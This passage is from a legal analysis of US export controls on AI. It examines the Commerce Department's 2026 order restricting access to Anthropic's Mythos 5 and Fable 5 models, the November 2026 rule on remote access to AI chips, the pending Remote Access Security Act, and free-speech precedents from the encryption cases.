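The risk of further bypasses gave the government a better argument than the demonstration itself. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and Fable 5 is the same model behind a set of filters. Outsiders had got past one filter within three days of the launch. Officials could reasonably worry about what the next bypass would expose, which Anthropic's tests could not show. Anthropic itself suspects that no developer can make a model completely resistant to such techniques, but it sees this as a reason against a recall, because no developer could release a new model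 if one narrow bypass justified recalling it.

Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

Because ECRA exempted the order from the APA, Anthropic could not use that law to make the department explain in court why Lutnick restricted Fable 5 but not GPT-5.5, when both could find the same flaws. Later in June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, which weakens the suspicion that officials were simply punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. But the order to Anthropic, unlike the request to OpenAI, carried criminal penalties.

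### Interim controls on emerging technology

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* identifies one as 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), the part of ECRA on emerging and foundational technologies. It reports that the Commerce Department had never used this provision against a commercial AI model.

The provision, as reproduced by FindLaw, directs the Secretary of Commerce to control certain technology and lets him use interim controls, such as telling a person that an export needs a license. Congress therefore expected BIS to use letters like the June 2026 order.

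But the power covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection of the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* requires the President to lead a "regular, ongoing interagency process" with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments to identify technologies essential to national security. The process must draw on several sources of information and include a period for public comment. The most natural reading is that the agencies identify a technology first, and BIS may then control it by letter until it publishes a regulation.

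On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had done this. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), cites the wrong paragraph of section 4817, one on levels of control, but the question was a good one. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, addressed part of it at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, explaining that the State, Defense and Energy Departments review license applications but do not have to approve is-informed letters.

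That answer is sound for most is-informed letters, which BIS sends under its own regulations, but it fails for section 4817 because the interagency process there determines what BIS may control. If no such process had identified Fable 5, Mythos 5 or models like them, Lutnick used the power without meeting its main condition.

The government has two replies. The first is that interim controls exist for emergencies and would be of little use if BIS had to wait for public comments on a model that was already online. But the word "interim" still has a purpose if it refers to the months between identifying a technology and publishing a rule about it. The second is that BIS did ask for comments in November 2018 on a list of technologies it might identify, which included artificial intelligence. At that point, though, BIS was asking how it should choose, and hardly anyone would infer from a category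 as broad as AI that a chatbot released in 2026 needs a license.

Lutnick exposed the order to this argument by citing section 4817, which BIS had not cited for its control on model weights. He probably did not need that section, because section 4813(a)(15) of ECRA also authorizes BIS to notify people individually that they need a license, without requiring it to identify an emerging technology. The House members asked whether he was relying on that provision too. A court that wanted to uphold the order could rely on that provision alone, provided that the order covered an export.

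Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that BIS could also have used a more public option, 0Y521, which is a holding category on the Commerce Control List for items that do not yet have a permanent entry. Every developer would then have known which technical features triggered the control.

### The rule on military intelligence

Lutnick's other ground was section 744.22(b) of the EAR. It lets BIS notify a company that it needs a license for "specific" exports or transfers of any item the EAR cover, if there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will use the item or obtain it by diversion. PocketLaw's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* lists the countries the regulation covers: Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus two country groups that include Iran and Cuba.

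Without such a notice, an exporter needs a license under this section only if it knows the item is going to military intelligence. A notice removes that condition, so the department did not have to show that Anthropic knew of any Chinese or Russian spy among its customers.

Lutnick wrote that the models posed an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Mayer Brown thinks public information about the models' hacking abilities gives that finding some factual basis. Judges would almost certainly accept it because they leave this kind of security prediction to the executive.

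The scope of the order is much harder to defend. The regulation names a few countries and refers to "specific" exports, and Lutnick restricted every export to every foreigner in the world. Is-informed letters usually deal with particular counterparties, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*, which regards the tool as familiar and this breadth as unprecedented. (Just Security published its essay before the letter became public and guessed that Lutnick had relied on BIS's authority over weapons of mass destruction.)

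The government could defend the order's scope by pointing to the word "diversion", but relying on the risk of diversion makes it harder to justify sorting users by nationality. A ban that covered only Russia would be easy to avoid, because a Russian officer could open an account through a company in Dubai or hide his location. But he could also get around the actual order by using an American front company, since Anthropic was allowed to keep serving Americans. The order also cut off a Canadian engineer working in Anthropic's own office, whom the company could identify and supervise.

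Even a clear mismatch might not have helped Anthropic in court, because the limits are in a BIS regulation, and the D.C. Circuit doubted in *Esquel* that an agency acts ultra vires merely by breaking its own rules.

Another ECRA provision fits model access better. As the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in a January 2021 rule, the act directs the President to control exports and also Americans' activities in connection with foreign military intelligence services. Answering questions for a Russian intelligence service would plausibly be such an activity, even if it was not an export. Lutnick did not rely on this power, which would have supported an order keeping such services off Fable 5 but not one cutting off an American software company's developers in Canada.

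### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Under ECRA and the EAR, the two main kinds of export are sending an item out of the United States and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The second kind is called a deemed export.

According to HEAL Security, Lutnick's first letter covered sending or taking the models out of the United States, moving them between or within foreign countries, and releasing them to foreign persons in the United States. None of this plainly describes a customer typing a question. The second letter made it clearer that the department was treating access as an export. In the passages quoted by Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Lutnick decided that certain partners could safely "access" Mythos 5, and so Anthropic no longer needed a license to "export" it to them.

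Rozenshtein separates three things the government might have been trying to control:

| What the government controls | What a foreign user would receive | Is it an export? | Who would be affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | A working copy of the model | Yes, if weights are technology or software and leave the country | Mainly Anthropic's foreign staff, if a release inside the country counts |
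| Certain answers | Text or code that helps with a controlled item | Probably, for those answers | Users who ask for such help |
| Access to the running model | A chance to ask it questions | Probably not | Every foreign user |

A control on model weights has the best legal basis, but it would not have affected ordinary customers, because the weights stay on the servers. It would mainly have affected foreign employees who work directly with the weights. Rozenshtein points out that Anthropic may have needed some of these employees to fix the problem.

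ECCN 4E091, the diffusion rule's entry for model weights, was still in the regulations in June. Lutnick could have begun enforcing it for these two models if they were above its training-compute threshold, but that would not have let him control access to them.

BIS already controls some software and equipment for breaking into computers. If Fable 5 gives a user in Toronto the information needed to build such software, that answer may well count as controlled technology under the EAR, and Anthropic has sent it to Canada. If the user is a Canadian visiting Boston, the answer could be a deemed export.

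This theory avoids the difficulty of calling mere access an export, because the user does receive something. But most answers have nothing to do with controlled items, and the EAR do not cover information that is already public. Lutnick's letter required a license for the models, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not mention answers or say which controlled items they might help someone make.

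On this theory, the government could justify a complete ban only by arguing that Anthropic could not reliably block the dangerous answers and so had to block all answers. Rozenshtein thinks the case for a ban would then depend on whether the filters worked, which the two sides disputed. The theory also has a legal problem, because a power to license certain exports does not obviously include a power to forbid everything that might lead to such an export.

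The department's remaining argument is that using the model is an export. The objections to this are based largely on BIS's own earlier statements.

### What BIS had said about cloud services

Companies have for many years sold foreigners remote access to software on American servers. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions on these services, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. In them, the bureau took the position that a foreigner who uses software remotely, without receiving technology or source code, has not received an export. Cloud companies widely relied on these opinions.

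BIS took a similar approach in a 2016 rule on the word "release". Under the EAR, a release happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange either one orally or in writing. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that BIS said briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing. A Fable 5 user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat the user's exchange with the model as a release of its technology.

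The treatment of ordinary programs supports the same conclusion. Programmers write source code and convert it into object code, which computers run. The EAR exclude object code from deemed exports, so an American company may give a Chinese employee in California a working copy of many programs without making a deemed export. It would be strange to treat letting that employee query a program on a remote server as more of an export than giving him the program.

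That comparison helps only with foreigners inside the United States. Sending object code abroad is an export, so developers in Canada have to rely on the simpler argument that the program never left the United States.

The government can fairly say that BIS was thinking about a different kind of software in 2014. An accounting program does the same calculations for everyone, whereas Fable 5 can produce technical knowledge on request, including knowledge its developer never wrote down. This difference is a good reason for BIS to reconsider its opinions, but it mostly supports controlling the answers that contain such knowledge. It does not make the rest of a user's conversation a release.

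The opinions do not bind a court either. A judge reading "release" independently would probably use them as evidence under *Skidmore*, which gives weight to consistency, and BIS had held the same view since 2009. If the government had prosecuted a cloud company for conduct before June 12, the company could also have argued that it lacked fair notice. In *FedEx*, the D.C. Circuit dismissed a similar complaint because BIS's position was already public, but here the public position was that no license was needed. Anthropic could not have used that defense after receiving Lutnick's letter. It could still have argued that a letter may require a license for an export but cannot make something an export that otherwise isn't.

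Mayer Brown also relies on the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS power over remote access. The House passed it in January 2026, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked that power. In *Esquel*, however, the D.C. Circuit rejected a similar argument based on a pending bill, which weakens this evidence.

The government already uses IEEPA to restrict some cloud services, through the Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia. But IEEPA protects "informational materials", and it lacks ECRA's exemption from the APA.

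### The argument from distillation

The government's best argument for treating access as an export is that a foreign laboratory with enough access to a model can eventually acquire much of what makes it valuable, even if the weights never leave California. The laboratory can do this through *distillation*, which means sending the model a very large number of questions and training its own model to imitate the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted its models' abilities this way.

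The Harvard Law Review essay answers by pointing to the EAR's exclusion for object code. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from object code, but the work is slow and difficult. The EAR do not treat handing over object code inside the United States as a release just because someone might attempt this, and the essay argues that access to a model should not count as a release just because someone might try to distill it.

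The answer is good but doesn't cover a laboratory that collects millions of replies to copy a model, because its access is no longer "theoretical or potential". The government could argue that the collection as a whole is information necessary to develop a powerful model. It would still have to show that the new model, an imitation with its own weights, is an item whose technology BIS controls. The argument would also justify a limit on bulk questioning by suspected laboratories much better than a ban on one foreigner asking one question.

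Lawyers who analyzed the order disagreed less than their conclusions suggest. Rozenshtein, writing three days after the order, called the government's legal framework "facially plausible", but he was thinking mainly of model weights and some of the models' answers. He found it "far from clear" that remote use of a model involved any export. The Harvard Law Review essay, written after Bloomberg published the letter, was more skeptical because the letter turned out to target the models themselves. Mayer Brown added that the department had not named the items for which the models were supposedly necessary technology.

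On an ordinary reading of ECRA, the critics are probably right about access. "Export" and "release" both describe something passing to a foreigner, and a Fable 5 user receives answers from the model. Some of those answers may be controlled, but receiving them is not the same as receiving the model.

### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic could have tested this in court, but it had confidentially filed for an initial public offering at a valuation above $900 billion, and Lutnick could restore access to its models with a letter. HSF Kramer concludes that a company may get faster and better results by cooperating than by suing.

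Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company whose software helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases, had no licenses at stake. It had a contract to use Fable 5, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. On June 23 it sued the government in the US District Court for the District of Columbia (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). It asked the court to throw out the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime.

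The order was addressed to Anthropic, so Legion had to trace its own losses to the government. Legion stressed in its complaint that Anthropic "took no independent action" and cut off access only under threat of penalties. That should be enough for standing, because the order left Anthropic no lawful way to serve Legion's Canadian developers without a license.

MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges the order exceeds ECRA, IEEPA and the APA. Legion also invoked the major questions doctrine and IEEPA's protection for informational materials. It argued that no export classification covers access to cloud-hosted models, but this does little to help its case because section 744.22(b) applies to "any item subject to the EAR", whether or not the item is listed.

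The exemption in section 4821 is an obvious obstacle to the APA claim. According to Rasser, Legion argued that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest". If a court agreed, Legion could say that Lutnick had not exercised a function "under" ECRA, so the exemption did not apply. FedEx tried this argument in a footnote, and the D.C. Circuit thought it merely repeated the ultra vires claim. Because Lutnick cited ECRA and the EAR, a judge in Washington would probably apply the exemption and hold Legion to the stricter test.

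Legion would have a stronger ultra vires claim than Changji did. Changji accepted that BIS could maintain an Entity List and argued about who belonged on it. Legion disputes whether the order falls within ECRA's central power over exports. The government would again cite the catch-all clause, but that clause covers only actions necessary to carry out ECRA and can hardly extend the act to new subjects.

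But Legion must also identify a specific prohibition. ECRA defines "export" but does not forbid BIS to control anything else, and section 4817 requires public comment but does not void an interim control issued without it. The government would still be more likely to win, though its advantage would be smaller than in *Esquel* or *FedEx*.

The major questions doctrine would help Legion more than a chip exporter. The power was new, BIS had long disclaimed a very similar one, and by Anthropic's count the order took a product away from hundreds of millions of people. But the Supreme Court has not decided whether the doctrine applies to foreign affairs statutes like ECRA, and it is unclear how a judge would combine the doctrine with the ultra vires test.

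The department lifted the order a week after Legion sued. Rasser, writing in late July, describes Legion's claims but no ruling on them. The government had a strong argument that the case was moot, meaning that a court had nothing left to decide. The order Legion wanted set aside was already gone, and the APA does not allow money damages for the lost weeks.

Courts make an exception when a defendant stops the disputed conduct voluntarily and might start again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his suit over the No Fly List after the government had taken him off it, because the government had failed to show that it would not put him back on for the same reasons. Another exception covers actions that end too quickly for courts to review, as one lasting eighteen days would, if the same plaintiff can reasonably expect to face them again.

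Legion could cite Kessler's testimony as evidence that the government might cut off access again. He told a House committee that BIS has "tools at our disposal" for restricting models whose developers do not cooperate with voluntary government testing before release. President Trump had set up that testing system by executive order on June 2. The government could answer that Anthropic had fixed the weakness behind the order and promised to give officials earlier access to its models. A general risk of new orders would therefore not be enough, and Legion would have to persuade the judge that the department was reasonably likely to restrict a model Legion used, on the same legal theory.

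## The November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips

Lutnick's June order depended on treating the use of a model over the internet as an export. BIS had a similar problem with chips. A Chinese company that could not buy H200s could rent time on them in another country, and existing controls generally did not stop it because the chips belonged to someone else and stayed where they were. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports that Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, is suspected of selling this kind of access.

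BIS responded with an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The same document rescinded the diffusion rule. The new rule requires a license for the chips that the data center uses, rather than treating the rental as an export.

### What section 744.24 requires

The main provision, a new section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center if the exporter knows that the data center will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that this will happen, so an exporter cannot avoid the requirement by not asking. BIS reviews license applications case by case.

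Morrison Foerster give the threshold for "significant" as more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold in H200s is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96 chips

A data center could supply these customers with up to 757 H200s without triggering the requirement. That limit is low for a rule aimed at advanced models, since 757 H200s running at 40 percent of their peak speed would need more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations at which the diffusion rule began to control a model's weights. But BIS also wants to restrict running advanced models, which can take far fewer chips than training them, and a low limit makes it harder for a Chinese company to split a large order among many providers.

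BIS adds together the computing power of "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. So an operator cannot avoid the rule by giving a Chinese customer remote access to 500 H200s at each of two such sites.

Suppose a Japanese company orders 2,000 H200s for a data center in Osaka and plans to rent 1,000 of them to an AI developer in Shenzhen. Those 1,000 chips have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million, so the supplier needs a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the rule as covering chips for any data center that will provide this kind of remote access, so the supplier would apparently need a license for all 2,000. That may be why Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves such customers from the rest.

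BIS made an exception for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that picks videos for a social media user, because it thinks they do not pose the same threat. If the customer in Shenzhen used its thousand chips only to recommend videos, the supplier would not need a license under this section. The supplier would have to know what its customer was running, and the customer could switch the same chips to training a chatbot.

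Under the rule, if a data center starts supplying significant computing power to these companies after its chips arrive, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer needs a license, even if they took no part in the original sale. Data centers that were doing so before the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

### Five more countries

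BIS also began requiring a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. It says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce may add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

The exemption for buyers with an American parent requires monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Under the exemption, a Malaysian cloud company's supplier needs a license for chips that an American-owned competitor in the same country can receive without one. If the APA applied, the supplier could have made BIS explain why the owner's nationality predicts the risk of diversion. BIS might answer that an American parent is easier to investigate and punish.

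This part of the rule is the easiest to defend. Requiring a license to ship a listed item to a listed country is the most traditional kind of export control, and ECRA plainly authorizes it.

BIS also warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with new license requirements, Entity List designations or import restrictions. The government would probably need a different statute for import restrictions, because ECRA's main powers concern exports.

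### Why BIS regulated the chip

Section 744.24 is an *end-use control*, which BIS has long used for weapons programs. For example, an exporter may need no license to ship an ordinary pump to a brewery, but need one if it knows the pump is going to a nuclear weapons plant.

ECRA expressly provides for the technique. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), a notice about a different rule, relies on the Commerce Department's authority under ECRA to keep a list of foreign persons "and end uses" that threaten national security and foreign policy, and to restrict exports, reexports and transfers of controlled items to them.

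Sending the chip to Osaka is already an export or a reexport, and BIS requires a license for that shipment because the chip will be rented out. The government therefore does not have to persuade a judge that the rental itself is an export. In the June order, Lutnick had no similar shipment to regulate because Fable 5 stayed on Anthropic's servers.

The design also fits better with BIS's old advisory opinions, which treated supplying computing power through the cloud as outside the EAR. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the new rule "materially narrows" that position without entirely overturning it. BIS can say that the service is still not an export and that it is only deciding who may receive the chips.

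BIS calls the control "a logical extension" of its existing ones, which already required a license to send these chips to a company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company operated. A Chinese developer gets much the same benefit from renting a thousand H200s as from owning them, so BIS's argument is reasonable as policy.

A data center operator could still make the argument that Changji made in *Esquel*. The provision on end uses refers to the same paragraph of ECRA's policies, which covers weapons proliferation, threatening military programs and similar dangers, and training a shopping assistant is none of these. BIS has already answered that the same computing power could help develop weapons or coordinate cyberattacks, and judges usually accept such predictions. BIS could also rely on the catch-all clause, which was enough in *Esquel*.

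A more general worry is that the technique has no obvious stopping point. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025) warned data center operators that American controls follow a chip "in perpetuity". If BIS can attach conditions to every later use of a chip, it can regulate much of what foreign data centers do, including services that ECRA does not mention. ECRA's requirement of a threat does limit this power, but a judge applying the strict ultra vires test would rarely enforce it.

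The technique also appears to miss chips that stay in the United States. Moving H200s from a warehouse in Texas to a data center in Virginia is neither an export nor a transfer within a foreign country. Section 744.24 therefore does not appear to stop the Virginia data center from renting those chips to a company in Shanghai, although it restricts the same rental from a data center in Osaka.

### Chips that are already abroad

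BIS's case is weaker when no chips are shipped. If the Osaka data center signs a customer in Shenzhen a year after getting its chips, BIS has to call the new contract a "transfer (in-country)".

The legal definitions give this some support. The EAR define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country, and ECRA's definition is much the same. If the data center used its chips for weather forecasting and now rents them to a Chinese AI developer, the end use has changed.

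It is less clear that anything has changed if the data center always rented out its chips and replaced a Korean customer with a Chinese one. The operator could say that it is still the end user and that the end use is still cloud computing. BIS might reply that the customer is the real end user. But then BIS's older license requirement for companies with Chinese parents would already have covered many rentals, which is hard to reconcile with the advisory opinions. BIS would do better to argue that supplying computing power to a Chinese company is a distinct end use, because its regulations now define it as one.

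A data center that began serving Chinese customers before November 2026 has an even better argument. If it just keeps serving them, there is no export, reexport or change of use for BIS to license, so requiring a license to continue looks much more like regulating the service itself.

This difficulty may explain why BIS chose to threaten these operators with "future export restrictions". It clearly has the power to refuse them new chips or put them on the Entity List. An operator that wants to replace its H200s in a few years will take that threat seriously, whether or not BIS could fine it for continuing. If BIS tried to fine an operator, the operator could argue that ECRA covers transactions in items and that it had not made such a transaction.

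The rule also makes claims about the legal status of data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access in the past. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". BIS would have a strong case against an operator that was secretly Chinese-owned or that lied to get its chips, because the earlier rules already covered both situations.

But an independent operator that openly rented out computing power could argue that it relied on BIS's own published opinions. Wiley thinks that before this rule, US export controls did not bar data centers from providing such access. In *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs express authority from Congress to make retroactive rules. BIS might respond that it is only explaining what the old rules meant. A court would then have to decide whether the operator had fair notice of that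 meaning, and the operator would have a much better case than FedEx did.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering a more direct solution. The House first passed a bill on remote access in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a new version, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). In March, that bill and a companion bill from two Republicans and two Democrats were before the Senate banking committee. The House bill had still not become law on June 25, when the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

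The House text of the *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), printed in the Congressional Record, would add "remote access" to the activities that ECRA lets the government control. It defines the term as a foreign person's access, through a network, to an item in a different location. The Secretary of Commerce would also have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The item could be a chip, but ECRA's definition also includes software.

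| Situation | License needed under the November rule? | Could BIS require one under the bill? |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier sends H200s to Osaka, where the operator will rent 1,000 to a Chinese company | Yes | Yes, for the rental itself |
| The Osaka operator began the same rental before the rule | Yes, by February 17, 2027, but on doubtful authority | Yes |
| A data center in Virginia rents 1,000 H200s to a Chinese company | Apparently not | Yes |
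| A user in Toronto asks questions of a model on a server in California | No | Probably, if the model counts as an item |

Several supporters of the bill have said that BIS lacks this power today. Representative Mike Lawler, its sponsor, told the House that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the Senate version, said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when someone trains a model on American chips remotely. In June 2026 two House members introduced another bill, the Cloud Security Act, on a similar premise. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026).

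A company challenging the rule would quote these statements, but they are weak evidence of what ECRA means. They come from a later Congress than the one that passed ECRA in 2018, and the D.C. Circuit gave little weight to a pending bill in *Esquel*. Legislators also sponsor bills to settle doubts about existing powers, not only to create new ones. Representative Gabe Amo, who managed the debate for the Democrats, said that current law does "not explicitly" cover remote access, which leaves room for an implied power. But he added that the bill would close this gap by giving BIS statutory authority, which a challenger could also quote.

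The Supreme Court has sometimes interpreted a statute in light of what Congress did later. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), it held that the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate tobacco as a drug, partly because Congress had passed six tobacco laws while the agency was denying that it had that power. BIS's old cloud opinions resemble the FDA's denials, but Congress has not enacted any law on the assumption that BIS was right. There has only been a vote in one chamber.

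The sponsors' statements also weaken the legal case for this rule less than the case for the June order, because they concern power over access and BIS has mostly claimed power over chips. They are most relevant to the data centers that were already serving Chinese customers, where BIS has no shipment on which to base its authority. Even for those data centers, the bill would not supply the clear prohibition that an ultra vires claim requires.

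John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, seems untroubled by the difference. He supported the Remote Access Security Act to make clear that export law covers cloud computing, and he co-sponsored the Cloud Security Act. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he welcomed BIS's rule as an important step and did not suggest that BIS needed a new law first.

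### Who wrote the rule

In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the President's advisory body on security, ordered and wrote the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. Before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, was finishing the rule, so the department probably did some of the work.

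This probably does not make the rule invalid. ECRA gives the President the power to control exports. The Secretary of Commerce carries out much of the act on the President's behalf, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy Departments and other agencies as appropriate. That arrangement does not stop the Secretary from issuing a text that the President's staff and another department drafted. Neither the Treasury nor the National Security Council could have amended the EAR alone, but the Commerce Department issued the rule.

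A challenger might cite *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954). In that case, the Supreme Court let a man facing deportation try to prove that the Attorney General had dictated an immigration board's decision, because regulations required the board to use its own judgment. ECRA does not make the Secretary independent of the President in that way. The argument would be stronger if the Treasury had overruled the Secretary without the President's approval, or if nobody had consulted the departments that ECRA names, but BIS's statement does not show either.

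The authorship could matter more in a dispute about what the rule means. Under *Kisor*, judges defer to an agency's reading of its own ambiguous regulation partly because they presume that the agency understands what it wrote and has expertise in the subject. If BIS later said that two data centers were "linked" because they shared a backup system, the operator could point out that BIS had credited other people with writing the definition. BIS could still rely on its experience with chips, but its statement about authorship gives a judge a reason to interpret the regulation without deferring to BIS.

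### Comments after the fact

The Commerce Department cited ECRA as its authority for skipping notice and comment, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), but BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027. It has a practical reason to consider them, because it has to apply terms such as "linked data centers" to networks that their operators understand better than it does.

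The rule also tightens checks on factories that make and package advanced chips for designers in countries that now face a license requirement. Morrison Foerster says some of the changes were unexpected and will have major effects on many industries. The firm advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds up computing power across sites, or raising their concerns through trade associations.

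A comment may help most of these companies more than a lawsuit would. A chip supplier that sued would have to find a clear prohibition in ECRA while still asking BIS for licenses, and a foreign data center would also depend on BIS for its next chips. BIS has backed away from a rule for reasons other than a lawsuit. In November 2025 it suspended for a year a rule that applied its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates as well, and in November 2026 it extended the suspension until January 10, 2027.

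But because of ECRA's exemption, BIS does not have to answer the comments or revise the rule. Existing data centers must have their licenses within 29 days of the comment period closing, so many will have to apply before they know whether BIS will change the rule.

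## Free-speech claims, from encryption code to model weights

ECRA exempts export controls from the APA (section 4821), so BIS may ignore every comment on its remote-access rule. The exemption still leaves room for constitutional claims, and judges have heard First Amendment challenges to export controls since the 1990s. Once a plaintiff shows that a rule restricts speech, the burden shifts to the government to justify the rule with evidence, which an ultra vires claim almost never requires.

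A free-speech claim is little help to Nvidia, since a chip is not speech. It could matter a good deal to AI developers, because the closest precedents are about encryption software, which, like model weights, is a file that makes a computer do something the government worries about.

### Three encryption cases

For most of the 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon. The State Department licensed its export until late 1996, when President Clinton transferred authority over most of these exports to the Commerce Department.

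In 1994 an engineer named Philip Karn asked the State Department about exporting *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with source code printed in the back. The department said he could export the book freely, but it classified a floppy disk containing the same code as a defense article. Karn sued, and in *Karn v. Department of State* (1996) a federal judge in Washington rejected his APA claim because the arms export statute bars courts from reviewing such classifications. The judge still considered the First Amendment claim. He assumed the code was speech but upheld the restriction because the government was worried about foreigners using the disk to hide their messages, not about the ideas on it. The D.C. Circuit sent the case back in 1997 because control over encryption exports had moved to the Commerce Department, and it did not rule on the speech question.

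Daniel Bernstein had more success, though it didn't last. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he wrote an encryption program, and the government told him he needed a license to publish it. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him two to one. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to state their ideas precisely and let colleagues check them. The dissenting judge thought the code was mainly a tool for encrypting messages.

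The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the panel's opinion, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the Commerce Department changed its rules to let people post publicly available encryption source code if they notified the government. A district judge dismissed what was left of the case in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's work.

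The third plaintiff was Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. According to the Sixth Circuit's opinion, *Junger v. Daley* (Martin, 2000), the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed a license. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but might need a license to send it electronically. Sobel, Rotenberg and colleagues (1999) filed a brief supporting him, arguing that text in a programming language is protected scientific expression.

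The court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. Martin compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. He added that national security can outweigh the interest in speech, but the evidence so far did not settle whether it did in this case. Because the rules had just changed, the court sent the case back without deciding whether they were constitutional.

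These cases support the claim that code is speech better than the claim that the government may not control its export, though people often remember them as establishing both. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the only appellate opinion that struck down the encryption controls.

### Licenses to speak

The central issue in *Bernstein* was *prior restraint*, forbidding speech in advance instead of punishing it afterward. A license requirement for publishing is the standard example. Courts are most suspicious of prior restraints because the public never hears what officials suppress. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government said publication would harm national security.

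Some licensing schemes are still lawful if they have safeguards. Maryland once required theaters to submit films to a board of censors. A theater manager named Ronald Freedman showed one without asking, and in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the scheme lacked three protections:

- The censor must, within a short and fixed time, either grant the license or go to court.
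- Any ban before the court rules may last only briefly, to keep things as they are.
- The court must decide promptly, and the censor has to prove that the film is unprotected.

The *Bernstein* panel compared the export rules with this list. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy, which hardly limited them. They had to decide within 90 days or refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. The rules gave rejected applicants no right to judicial review.

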